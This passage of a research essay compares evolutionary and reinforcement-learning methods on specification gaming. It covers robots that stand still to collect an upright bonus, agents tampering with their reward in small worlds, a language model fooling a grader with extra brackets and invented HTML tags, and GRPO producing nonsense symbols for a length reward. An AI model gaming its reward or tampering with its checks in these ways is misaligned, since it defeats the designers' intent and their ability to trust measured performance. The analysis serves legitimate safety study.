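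The walker belongs with the evolved agents because its training algorithm doesn't backpropagate reward through the network, though *Specification Gaming Examples* calls it an "RL agent" and Ha calls the algorithm a population-based policy gradient method. The algorithm draws candidates at random, each a list of network weights and body dimensions. In the main experiments, each generation had 192 candidates, each scored by its average reward over 16 trials. The algorithm then makes essentially the OpenAI-ES update, except that it also adjusts how widely each number varies between candidates. Ha notes that both methods derive from the same part of the 1992 REINFORCE paper. The stricter count of the examples list left the walker unplaced. Adding it would raise the evolutionary total from 25 to 26, compared with 24 reinforcement learning cases.

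The two tall bodies are therefore not a case of evolution and gradient training finding the same exploit. They do show how much the result depends on the freedom to change the body. In the main experiments, Ha let each dimension change by at most 75% of its original value. A falling walker moves forward by roughly its own height, so under this limit it could not reach the exit by falling, and it learned to hop on the easier course. On a harder course with obstacles, both segments of one leg grew from 34 units to about 59, almost the maximum of 59.5.

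The long legs depended just as much on the reward, which did not penalize leg size. When Ha added a bonus for small legs on the easier course, the same algorithm shrank their area to 8% of the original, and the walker could still complete the task.

Switching to a policy gradient to choose the body might not change much. PPO can assign credit to separate actions during a trial, but Ha's walker keeps the same body for the whole trial, so choosing the body is in effect a single action whose reward is the trial's total. REINFORCE would adjust that choice by the same rule that Ha used.

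### Settings that close loopholes by accident

Ending an episode at the first lost life helps an agent learn to avoid dying. Ending it when a humanoid falls saves computing time and also helps PPO, because thrashing on the ground would otherwise lower the apparent value of the good steps before the fall. Each setting can also remove an exploit, although neither is mainly meant to prevent specification gaming. If researchers use such settings more often with gradient training, evolved agents will seem more prone to gaming even if the optimizers are equally good at finding loopholes. The shaping rewards that researchers often add for reinforcement learners have the opposite effect, making those learners seem more prone to gaming.

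The few frequencies reported in these cases cannot settle the matter. One of the three Canonical ES runs found the Q*bert scoring bug, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. None of the three OpenAI-ES runs found it, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 71%. Go-Explore's 51 out of 57 is a much more precise figure, but it concerns a different game and a search method that is neither evolutionary nor gradient-trained.

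A match also becomes likely once enough people have tried both methods, even if one finds the exploit far more often. Suppose an exploit turns up in 10% of evolutionary runs and 1% of reinforcement learning runs, and researchers carry out 500 runs of each. The chance that both methods find it at least once is

$$\big(1-0.9^{500}\big)\big(1-0.99^{500}\big)\approx 0.99.$$

The literature would then almost certainly contain a match, despite a tenfold difference in how often the two methods exploit the flaw.

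## Why the choice of optimizer could matter

If two training methods exploit the same flaw in the same task at very different rates, the cause must be how they search. Skalse and colleagues define hackable rewards only by how the true reward and the proxy, the reward the designer wrote down, rank the available policies, so their definition does not depend on the search method.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never reverses the owner's order, though it can rate two choices equally when the owner prefers one.

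That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 points under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy and one point under the owner's reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

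Evolution often trains fully deterministic networks. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so some useful unhackable proxy exists for them. This doesn't necessarily favour evolution, because the designer may have chosen a different proxy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. The definition doesn't refer to an optimizer either, and a training run may never reach that best policy.

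Neither definition specifies which policies a method reaches or how soon. The probability of encountering the relevant policies depends on the optimizer, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight hackability by this probability.

### Selection on errors in the score

Suppose an algorithm scores $K$ candidates and keeps the best. Each score is partly merit and partly error, so the winner has probably benefited from both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the size of the effect for normally distributed scores. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

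$$\text{measured lead} = s\,\kappa_K, \qquad \text{true lead} = h^2 s\,\kappa_K .$$

For a thousand candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 3.2. If $s$ is 10 points and half the variance in scores is error, the winner scores about 32 points above average, but its true performance is only about 16 points above average.

Elitism can make such an error permanent. MAP-Elites, for example, replaces a stored solution only when another gets a higher score. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a one-legged robot that MAP-Elites had stored with an excellent score of 2,648. When the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over. The algorithm had tested each solution in only one episode, so this one had probably been lucky. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), a search like this can end up storing mostly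 lucky, mediocre solutions.

Repeated testing distinguishes luck from specification gaming, because the scoring error that an exploit produces recurs when the candidate is tested again. The thirty extra episodes that Such and colleagues gave their ten best networks would therefore remove lucky networks and keep those with a reliable exploit.

A genetic algorithm needs to find a network with an exploit only once. If one mutant in a thousand has an exploit, a population of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and elitism then preserves it. An average over the whole population would give the same mutant a weight of one thousandth. Genetic algorithms and MAP-Elites should therefore be especially good at retaining rare exploits.

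Reinforcement learners also select actions partly because of errors. A Q-learner takes the action with the highest forecast reward, and that forecast is often too high. As Milano and Nolfi explain, TD3, a related algorithm for continuous movements, counters this by learning two forecasts and using the lower one. But errors in a forecast don't last as long as errors in the reward. When an agent acts on a forecast that is too high, it receives less reward than expected, and training corrects the forecast. If the reward itself is wrong, the agent does receive the reward it expected, so training reinforces the mistake.

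PPO has some protection against luck, because it compares each reward with what its value function predicted for that situation. An easy start raises both the reward and the prediction, so the agent gets little credit for it. OpenAI-ES compares total scores, which include the effect of a lucky start. Milano and Nolfi tested both on a simulated volleyball game in which the launch of the ball strongly affects the score. PPO learned the game, but OpenAI-ES succeeded only when every launch was followed by its mirror image, which balanced the luck between the two sides.

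### Averaging over a cloud of networks

OpenAI-ES tries to raise the average score of its cloud of noisy copies,

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the copies spread around the centre $\theta$. An exploit that works only for a very exact setting of the weights will fail in most copies, which dilutes it.

An invented example with a single weight shows how much. Most settings of the weight score 1. One region is a broad hill, where every copy scores 10. Elsewhere there is an exploit, a spike only 0.01 wide that scores 100. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 4% of the copies in a cloud centred on the spike land on it, so the cloud's average is

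$$1 + 99\times\frac{0.01}{0.1\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 5 .$$

The spike has a lower average score than the hill, although its peak is ten times as high. If the exploit at the spike's peak scores 1,000, however, the spike's average is about 41, which is higher than the hill's. The two averages are equal when the spike's height is about 227.

Real networks have many weights, and an exploit can be narrow in several directions at once. If the spike is equally narrow in two directions, only 0.16% of the copies hit it, and it must be about 5,700 high to match the hill. Smoothing should therefore work well against exploits that depend on the exact values of many weights.

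This calculation uses raw scores. OpenAI-ES normally uses ranks instead, as *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) had recommended. Suppose that 4 copies out of 100 land on the spike, 50 land on the hill equally far away in the opposite direction, and 46 are scattered evenly over the floor. If we count raw points above the floor, a spike of 100 contributes 396 and the hill 450, so the centre moves towards the hill. A spike of 1,000 contributes 3,996, so the centre moves towards the spike. With ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, the spike copies contribute 1.9 in total and the hill copies 10.6, so the centre moves towards the hill however high the spike is.

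Ranking has a different effect if the algorithm also discards low scorers. The canonical evolution strategy of Chrabaszcz and colleagues averages only the best 50 of its 798 copies. If its centre were on the spike and the surroundings were flat, about 32 copies would land on the spike and take the first 32 places, which carry 92% of the weight. The next centre would stay close to the spike, even though the average copy scores poorly there. This strategy should hold on to narrow exploits much better than OpenAI-ES does, and it was the one that found the scoring bug in Q\*bert, though in only one of three runs.

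For language models, Qiu and colleagues standardise the scores but don't rank them or apply a cutoff. With thirty copies, this limits a lone outlier's score to $\sqrt{29}\approx 5.4$, but the other copies then get only about −0.2 each, so the outlier still dominates that update. Thirty copies also give a poor estimate of the cloud's average. If one copy in a thousand has an exploit, 97% of updates will include no such copy, and the rest will usually include one that strongly influences the update.

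### What smoothing does in practice

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* compares OpenAI-ES with an ordinary gradient follower on artificial landscapes with two parameters. On one landscape, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. The gradient follower reaches the end, but ES with widely spread copies stops early because too many of them fall off the path. On another, a row of small peaks leads towards a higher region. The gradient follower gets stuck on the first peak, while ES with widely spread copies passes over all of them.

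If the narrow path led to an exploit, smoothing would keep the search from reaching it. But smoothing could also help a search reach an exploit, because a wide cloud of copies can cross a region without reward that would stop a search following the plain gradient. On a ring-shaped landscape with a hole in the middle, the wide cloud's centre settles in the hole, where the score is lowest, because most copies land on the high ground around it. The network at the centre can therefore behave quite differently from the copies that earned the reward.

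The same paper tests whether this preference for broad regions appears in a realistic task. The researchers trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using OpenAI-ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method similar to PPO. They took ten networks with similar scores from each method, made a thousand randomly altered copies of each network, and measured how much of the original score the typical copy kept. The ES networks were significantly more robust than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when the alterations were as small as the algorithm's own mutations.

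The experiment tested these networks on walking, so it shows that OpenAI-ES tends to find broad solutions, but not that it avoids exploits. That would follow only if exploits tend to be narrower than intended solutions.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give some evidence that penalising steep gradients reduces reward hacking. They trained language models with a version of GRPO and added this penalty, which steers training towards flatter regions. They assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions, so a proxy that changes sharply between two such actions must be wrong about at least one of them.

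In one test, a second language model graded answers to school mathematics problems, and the model in training learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew steeper as the hacking began. Without any penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% correct answers to 1.9%. With the usual KL penalty, it reached 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty, 67.8%.

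This result supports the smoothing argument, but also shows that a gradient-trained learner can get a similar benefit without evolution. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty might lead a model into a region that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this happen. Such regions exist in other tasks. For example, Sims's falling creatures scored better the taller they were and needed no precise control, so averaging over nearby variants would not have removed the exploit.

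It is also unclear what counts as narrow for a language model. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*) trained a model with four billion parameters using both ES and GRPO. After one task, ES had moved the weights 87 units from their starting values and GRPO had moved them 1 unit, yet the two models were about equally accurate. Most of the ES movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. The noise ES added to each copy of the model had a standard deviation of only 0.0015 per weight, but over four billion weights this puts each copy about 95 units from the centre. An exploit that depends on a few weights could easily survive that noise, while one that depends on millions might not.

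Hoy and colleagues also blended the two trained models in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy. The two methods can therefore end up far apart in weight space without finding different kinds of solution.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

Policy-gradient methods also smooth the reward, as Salimans and colleagues point out, by averaging over random actions, so they maximise the average reward over everything a single randomised policy might do. This makes them more similar to ES than Qiu and colleagues suggest when they argue that ES is harder to hack because it optimises a distribution of solutions, while reinforcement learning optimises a single one. Each method should favour exploits that still work under the kind of noise it uses.

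Action noise is hardest on long, exact sequences. Suppose an exploit takes 100 steps and a single wrong action ruins it. If the agent has a 5% chance of error at each step, it succeeds with a probability of

$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. A deterministic policy that has found the sequence can repeat it every time, provided that the environment also repeats itself. Parameter noise doesn't interfere within a trial.

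The noise in PPO's actions usually shrinks during training, so Milano and Nolfi's claim that PPO cannot reach such exact strategies is too strong as a general rule. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the agent completes the same 100 steps about 90% of the time. But it must first find the exploit while its actions are still noisy, or get enough reward for partial success to keep moving towards it.

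The noise is also a setting that researchers can change. Milano and Nolfi added random variation to the actions of robots trained with OpenAI-ES. A very small amount improved results on two of three walking tasks and made no significant difference on the third, while noise as large as PPO's worsened results on all three. Adding action noise to evolution should reduce its advantage in finding exact exploits, and a policy-gradient method should get somewhat better at finding them if it explores with parameter noise.

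Action noise has the opposite effect on exploits that take only one step. If a language model has a 0.1% chance of writing a particular token at each position, it will write that token at least once in 39% of 500-token answers. If the token raises the reward, training can reinforce it immediately. Qiu and colleagues propose this as a reason why models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write nonsense symbols when rewarded for short answers.

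In the ES runs by Qiu and colleagues, the copies of the model always chose the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.1% therefore goes unused until a change in the weights makes it the most probable. This should delay or prevent the discovery of one-token exploits. Their broader explanation is that weight noise smooths a jagged reward better than token noise does, which they call a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

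### Credit for a whole trial and credit for each step

An evolutionary algorithm uses only the total reward from a trial, so the timing of the reward doesn't matter. A reinforcement learner has difficulty assigning credit when the only reward comes at the end of a long trial, which is one reason designers add shaping rewards. An evolved agent trained on the final result alone would never encounter the loopholes that shaping rewards create.

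Reinforcement learners also commonly discount later rewards, which makes credit easier to assign but can change which behaviour is best. Consider a race that lasts up to 1,000 steps. An agent can circle for a bonus of 1 point every 10 steps, or head straight for the finish and earn 200 points at step 500. Circling earns 100 points in total, so an algorithm that compares whole trials prefers to finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, the comparison is

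$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{10k}\approx 9.5 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 200\times 0.99^{500}\approx 1.3 .$$

Discounting makes the learner favor circling, so the exploit in this race comes from the discount rather than from the designer's total reward. Salimans and colleagues list as one advantage of evolution strategies that they don't need discounting.

Whole-trial scoring can also lead to gaming, because a bonus for every step spent upright adds up to a large total even if the robot does nothing else. A deterministic controller can collect that total by holding still, as Milano and Nolfi's evolved robots did. Noise in a policy constantly pushes the robot off balance, so the policy has to learn to recover, and the bonus can then help it learn to walk. Shaping rewards should therefore cause more gaming in reinforcement learning when evolution can do without them, but they may cause more gaming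 in evolution when both methods receive the same ones.

### Predictions for different exploits

The table compares the methods at their usual settings, which are deterministic actions for the two evolutionary algorithms and noisy actions with discounting for the policy gradient.

| Type of exploit | Genetic algorithm with elitism | OpenAI-ES with ranks | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with many different weights and actions | Likely | Likely | Likely |
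| Needs exact values for many weights | Keeps it once found | Usually loses it | May keep it if the gradient leads there |
| Needs a long, exact sequence of actions | Can repeat it | Can repeat it if most nearby networks can too | Unlikely while the noise is large |
| Needs one rare action | Must first become the preferred action | Must become the preferred action in enough copies | Likely to sample it early |
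| Gives small rewards now at the cost of a large one later | Only if the total is higher | Only if the total is higher | Possible even if the total is lower |

No optimizer is consistently the most prone to gaming. A genetic algorithm should be best at finding delicate exploits, and a policy gradient at finding exploits that begin with one lucky action. OpenAI-ES should miss many delicate exploits but still find broad ones. A benchmark made up mostly of glitches that require exact timing would therefore make evolution look worse, and one made up of short tricks with words or symbols would make reinforcement learning look worse.

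## Controlled comparisons in simulated robots and games

A controlled comparison gives several algorithms the same task and the same reward. Milano and Nolfi did this with simulated walking robots and varied one part of the reward, a bonus for staying upright. The bonus is a shaping reward, so a robot that has not yet learned to walk can still earn some reward by not falling over.

The experiments used three tasks. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2D a two-legged one, both in the physics simulator PyBullet. In Bipedal Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross a course with obstacles. OpenAI-ES, PPO, TD3 and SAC each trained agents in ten runs with the bonus and ten without it. The best agent from each run was then tested for five episodes to measure how far it travelled. Distance is a good check on the reward because a robot can't increase it by standing still.

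### The bonus for staying upright

| Algorithm | Hopper and Walker2D, no bonus | Hopper and Walker2D, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Walks |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Does better |
| SAC | Walks in most runs | Similar average distance, less variation between runs |

A bonus for not falling had opposite effects on OpenAI-ES and PPO. Robots evolved with OpenAI-ES collected the bonus by staying still and travelled almost no distance, while those evolved without it walked. Robots trained with PPO needed the bonus and fell over without it.

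Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but it is enough to detect a difference this large. If all ten evolved robots stood still and none of the ten trained with PPO did, the true share of runs with this outcome is probably at least 69% for evolution and at most 31% for PPO.

On Bipedal Hardcore, all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it. Milano and Nolfi conclude that a bonus like this helps an algorithm that can't otherwise learn to walk and harms one that can. They think it helped some of SAC's runs on the other two tasks and hindered others, leaving the average about the same.

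Milano and Nolfi's main explanation is the noise in PPO's actions, which makes walking harder to learn and the bonus more useful. But the bonus also helped TD3, whose policy is deterministic like the evolved ones. They infer that the algorithms also differ in how well they explore, whether or not their policies are random. Noise during training could also explain this result, because TD3 normally adds noise to its actions while it gathers experience.

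Network size also varied along with the algorithm. The evolved robots had networks with 64 internal neurons, while PPO's had two layers of 256. PPO's settings came from a public collection for standard benchmarks. Those settings were probably chosen with the bonus switched on, which may account for some of PPO's trouble without it.

### Gaming or a poor local optimum

A robot that stands still has not done its job, but it may not have maximised its reward either. Krakovna's list of examples is meant to exclude behaviour that is merely suboptimal, so failing the task is not enough for inclusion.

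Suppose a robot earns a bonus of $b$ for every step it spends upright, and a trial lasts $T$ steps unless the robot falls. A robot that stands still earns $bT$. One that walks also earns $v$ per step for moving forward, but if it falls at step $\tau$, it earns only $\tau(b+v)$. Walking therefore pays better only if

$$\frac{v}{b} > \frac{T}{\tau} - 1 .$$

A walker that never falls has $\tau = T$, so it beats standing still at any forward speed. A walker that falls a fifth of the way through the trial has to earn more than four times as much from moving forward as from the bonus. Robots that are just starting to walk fall early, so once a search has found one that stands reliably, its first attempts at walking will usually lower the score. The search may then keep the standing robot even though a good walker would earn more. Such a solution is called a local optimum because it scores better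 than anything close to it, but not better than everything else.

Without the bonus, standing still earns nothing and falling forward earns a little, so a search no longer gets stuck standing still. It can improve from a fall to a single step, and from there to a walk.

On this account, the evolved robots got stuck in a local optimum. Milano and Nolfi write that standing still maximised the reward from the bonus alone, but a robot that walked without falling would earn more overall, because it would collect the same bonus plus the reward for moving forward.

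The reward is still flawed, because the bonus means that a robot that walks a short way and then falls can score lower than a stationary one, despite travelling further. The two robots then rank in opposite orders under the written reward and the real goal, which makes the reward hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it. Milano and Nolfi report the trained robots' distances but not their rewards, so we don't know whether PPO's walkers received less reward than the stationary robots.

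Whether the stationary robot is gaming its reward therefore depends on which walking robot we compare it with. It can earn more reward than a clumsy walker, but a good walker would earn more reward and travel farther. It seems fair to call this specification gaming, though it is a weaker case than the boat in CoastRunners, which scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally.

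One could test this by taking a robot that already walks well, scoring it with the bonus switched on, and then continuing to train it with OpenAI-ES. If it outscores a stationary robot and keeps walking, the original runs were stuck in a local optimum. If it stops walking as training continues, the objective favours standing still.

OpenAI-ES maximises the average score of copies of a robot with random noise added to their weights. Many copies of a good walker may fall, so standing still could have the better average even if the best walker scores higher. The experimenter would therefore have to score the copies as well as the unperturbed robot. Milano and Nolfi kept the noise fixed at 0.02, so repeating the runs with smaller and larger values would also be useful.

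The right fix depends on why the robot stands still. If it is stuck and a good walk would earn more reward, a better search algorithm could find that walk. If standing still earns the most reward, a better algorithm will only find it more reliably, and the designer has to change the reward.

### Players that stay in one place

Milano and Nolfi found a similar tendency to stay put in two Atari games. In Centipede, the player shoots from the bottom of the screen at a centipede that winds down toward it. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained agents with OpenAI-ES and PPO, five times each.

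In both Centipede and Breakout, the agents evolved with OpenAI-ES moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game. The agents trained with PPO moved around, and in Breakout they learned to intercept the ball from different positions. Staying put earned a very high score in Centipede, where OpenAI-ES beat PPO, but it was a poor strategy in Breakout, where PPO did better.

The Breakout result is not specification gaming, because PPO earned more points by playing the game as intended than the evolved agents did with their strategy. OpenAI-ES found a simple strategy that worked fairly well and failed to find a better one.

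Centipede is harder to classify. Staying in one spot is a good discovery if the aim is to score as many points as possible, but a score exploit if the aim is to train an agent that can respond to threats anywhere on the screen. The robots could be judged separately by the distance they travelled, but the Centipede experiment measured only points, so its results don't show whether the evolved agents played the game better than PPO's or just found an easier way to score.

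Milano and Nolfi attribute the difference to the noise in PPO's actions. But being able to hold a position exactly made OpenAI-ES better at one game and worse at the other, so this ability isn't the same as a tendency to game the score.

### Rewards designed for one kind of training

In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) found evolution strategies effective on a wide variety of control problems, but argued that rewards optimised for evolutionary algorithms may not suit reinforcement learning, and vice versa. A comparison that uses only one reward may therefore favour one side. Milano and Nolfi also write that comparing algorithms without first optimising the reward for each "can be useless".

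This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to know which algorithm produces the best walker, but it is less useful for measuring specification gaming. An experimenter who adjusts each reward until the agent behaves properly removes the behaviour the experiment is supposed to measure.

On Hopper and Walker2D with the upright bonus, OpenAI-ES games the reward more often than PPO. This doesn't show which algorithm would game its reward more often if people wrote rewards to suit it. Someone using OpenAI-ES on these tasks would learn to leave the bonus out, while someone using PPO would keep it. Both robots would then walk without gaming their rewards.

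The standard PyBullet rewards are a poor basis for answering the first question in general. The bonus is there because it helps reinforcement learners, so people are more likely to have noticed and fixed its side effects on them than on evolved agents. A fairer test would use many rewards, written by people who did not know which algorithm would be trained on them. It would also have to include sparse rewards, such as a single reward for reaching the end of the course, since evolution handles those more easily than reinforcement learning does.

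Even a suitable reward does not prevent every exploit. Sims's twitching swimmers drew energy from errors in the simulated physics, and a better reward for swimming would not have corrected those errors.

The training budget can also bias a comparison. Milano and Nolfi discuss an earlier experiment in which TRPO, the policy-gradient method similar to PPO, beat an evolution strategy on 11 of 12 control problems when both had the same number of simulation steps. But each TRPO step took more computation, and Salimans and colleagues found that OpenAI-ES and TRPO performed about equally well with the same amount of computation. An unfair budget could bias a comparison of specification gaming in either direction. An agent with too little training may appear not to game its reward only because it has not yet found the exploit, as happened with the scoring bug in Q\*bert, or it may appear to game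 its reward because it has not yet found anything better than standing still.

### Looking for faults on purpose

Software testers also use evolution and reinforcement learning to find faults, and they count how many they find. Their experiments come closer to establishing a rate than collections of anecdotes do, though they measure fault-finding rather than specification gaming.

In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and built a system to find such bugs automatically. Wuji uses reinforcement learning to train agents to play a game, and evolution to keep them from all settling on the same way of playing. It selects for both progress towards winning and exploration of new situations. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), Wuji looks for crashes, places where the player gets stuck, badly balanced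 difficulty and invalid game states.

Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on one simple game and two commercial ones. It found three bugs in the commercial games that the developers had not known about. Wuji combines evolution with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't favour either method.

In a later experiment, researchers working with the game company NetEase put 76 real bugs from the company's records back into five of its games and compared how many of them Wuji and four other testing strategies found. Each strategy ran five times on each game for 12 hours per run, a total of 1,500 hours of computing.

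| Strategy | Average number of bugs found, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 11.4 | 15.0% |
| A2C, a policy-gradient method | 12.6 | 16.6% |
| DQN | 14.2 | 18.7% |
| A2C with an extra reward for novelty | 17.2 | 22.6% |
| Wuji | 17.6 | 23.2% |

Wuji's lead over A2C with the novelty reward was less than half a bug, while adding that reward to A2C raised its average by 4.6 bugs. Changing the reward therefore made a much larger difference than switching from the best pure reinforcement learner to the best hybrid. None of the strategies used evolution alone, so the experiment can't show how many bugs evolution would find without reinforcement learning.

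No strategy found more than a quarter of the bugs on average, and all five missed 36 of the 76. Some of the misses show why these counts are only indirect evidence about specification gaming. In one game, where players build towers to defend against monsters, two bugs appear only if the player destroys all the towers. The learners earned reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them, so they avoided the actions that would have revealed these bugs, and only the random strategy found them.

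A tester gets credit for every bug, including bugs that lose the game, but only bugs that raise the score help an agent game its reward. A method that explores widely could therefore be very good at finding crashes yet rarely learn to repeat a glitch that raises its score. A method that explores very little may still exploit such a glitch consistently once it finds one.

Some bugs can be found only by playing well. Certain skills in the tower game become available only in the last 45 seconds, and random play did not find the bugs in them. Any advantage the learners had in finding these bugs came partly from being better at the game.

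Other comparisons measure how much of a game an algorithm can reach. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* applied the Go-Explore search to large game maps. The search covered far more of the map than a reinforcement learner rewarded for curiosity, and could cover a game world 1.5 kilometres square within ten hours on one machine. This is a strong result for search, but Go-Explore doesn't evolve a policy, and it can reach a place without finding a fault there.

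Tests of simulated driving are less relevant to the question, because the search often generates the test scenarios rather than the driving agent. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) used evolutionary algorithms to create difficult situations for three agents already trained by reinforcement learning, one of them a self-driving car. Their system searches for situations that are likely to cause a failure and that differ from one another. An older tool, INDAGO, is designed only to maximise the number of failures, which can produce many versions of the same one.

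Bartlett and colleagues compared their system with INDAGO, so both systems used search. Even a comparison between evolution and reinforcement learning in this setting would show which is better at making an existing driver fail, not which is more likely to produce a driver that earns its reward in an unintended way.

Researchers have also begun to test games with language models. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) tried such agents on two large commercial online games. In *GBQA*, a benchmark of games with planted bugs, the best model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which found 48.39% of the bugs. These agents use general knowledge that they did not acquire by training on a game's score, so their results provide little evidence about evolution or reinforcement learning as ways of training a player.

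### Differences within each family

Milano and Nolfi's results vary as much within reinforcement learning as between the two families. Without the bonus, on Hopper and Walker2D, SAC usually walked, as OpenAI-ES did, while PPO fell. If they had compared OpenAI-ES only with SAC, they would have found much less difference in how the methods depend on the bonus.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared five gradient-trained algorithms (PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow) in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Three experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 episodes involved reward hacking. A3C had the highest rate, at 26.4%, and SAC the lowest, at 17.8%.

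If the labelled episodes were spread evenly over the algorithms, each algorithm had about 430. With that many independent episodes, sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 8.6 percentage points. But episodes from the same training run tend to resemble one another, and A3C and SAC are the two extremes of five algorithms, which makes the gap look like stronger evidence than it is.

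The environments could also explain SAC's low rate. The rate of specification gaming was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% in the simulated robot tasks, a larger gap than the one between A3C and SAC. The usual version of SAC controls continuous movements, while DQN chooses from a fixed list of actions. Shihab and colleagues do not explain how they ran such algorithms on both kinds of task. If most of SAC's episodes came from the robot tasks, its rate would have been low even if it was as prone to gaming as the other algorithms.

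They attribute A3C's high rate to "aggressive exploration" and SAC's low rate to conservative updates. This explanation is not very convincing, because SAC gets a bonus for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration. The definition of a hack may also affect the rates. For the robots, the intended goal included energy efficiency, so an agent that ran fast but wasted energy might count as hacking a reward based mainly on speed.

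A second experiment by Shihab and colleagues changed the rewards in five custom-built environments, over 600 runs. The hacking rate was 31.2 points lower when rewards matched the intended goal closely than when they matched it poorly. Frequent rewards lowered the rate by 18.7 points compared with rare ones, while complicated rewards raised it by 9.4 points. The first two effects are much larger than the gap between A3C and SAC, though the two experiments used different environments.

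The finding about frequent rewards is consistent with the robots that stood still, because a frequent reward can be for the wrong thing. Those robots received a bonus at every step for being upright, which they could do without walking. Rewarding a robot at every step for moving forward gives it regular feedback about the task. Shihab and colleagues found that frequent rewards were especially helpful when they were also well matched to the goal.

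Evolutionary algorithms also differ from one another. In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) tested four of them in two small worlds where an agent can interfere with its own reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds but can change the reward so that rocks count too. In the other world, it should water tomatoes but can interfere with what the reward function observes so that unwatered tomatoes appear watered.

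One of the four algorithms, NEAT, selected networks mainly for their scores. The other three, including MAP-Elites, also searched for different kinds of behaviour, and they were better at finding and keeping solutions that did not tamper. Nilsen also found that the opportunity to tamper could limit how well the algorithms learned the intended task.

The diverse searches have an advantage partly because they return a collection of solutions. MAP-Elites can keep a safe solution alongside a tampering one that scores higher, whereas an algorithm that selects only for score will tend to discard the safe one. Someone still has to pick the safe solution from the collection, using something other than the score.

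## Controlled comparisons in language models

The main evidence that evolution games its objective less than reinforcement learning comes from an experiment on brevity. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters, to give short answers. They used either their evolution strategy (ES) or GRPO. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, $s$, and rewarded the model's answer $y$ by

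$$R = -\,\big|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\big|,$$

where len counts characters. Only the length of the answer mattered, so a wrong answer of the right length earned the full reward.

### Short answers and nonsense

The training set had only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with the answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Its listed answer was "No", although "Yes" follows from the premises. This error hardly matters, because a model that writes "Yes" loses one character's worth of reward.

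Both methods learned from 30 answers per question in each iteration, and each run lasted 1,000 iterations. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting four times and tested the models on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is. For GRPO, they set the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty to zero and to ten values from 0.01 to 1. For ES, they used no KL penalty and tried three noise levels $\sigma$.

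With $\beta$ at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. This did not happen with stronger penalties, or with ES at any noise level. The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means an answer 2,000 characters off. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Nonsense seen in some models |
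|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
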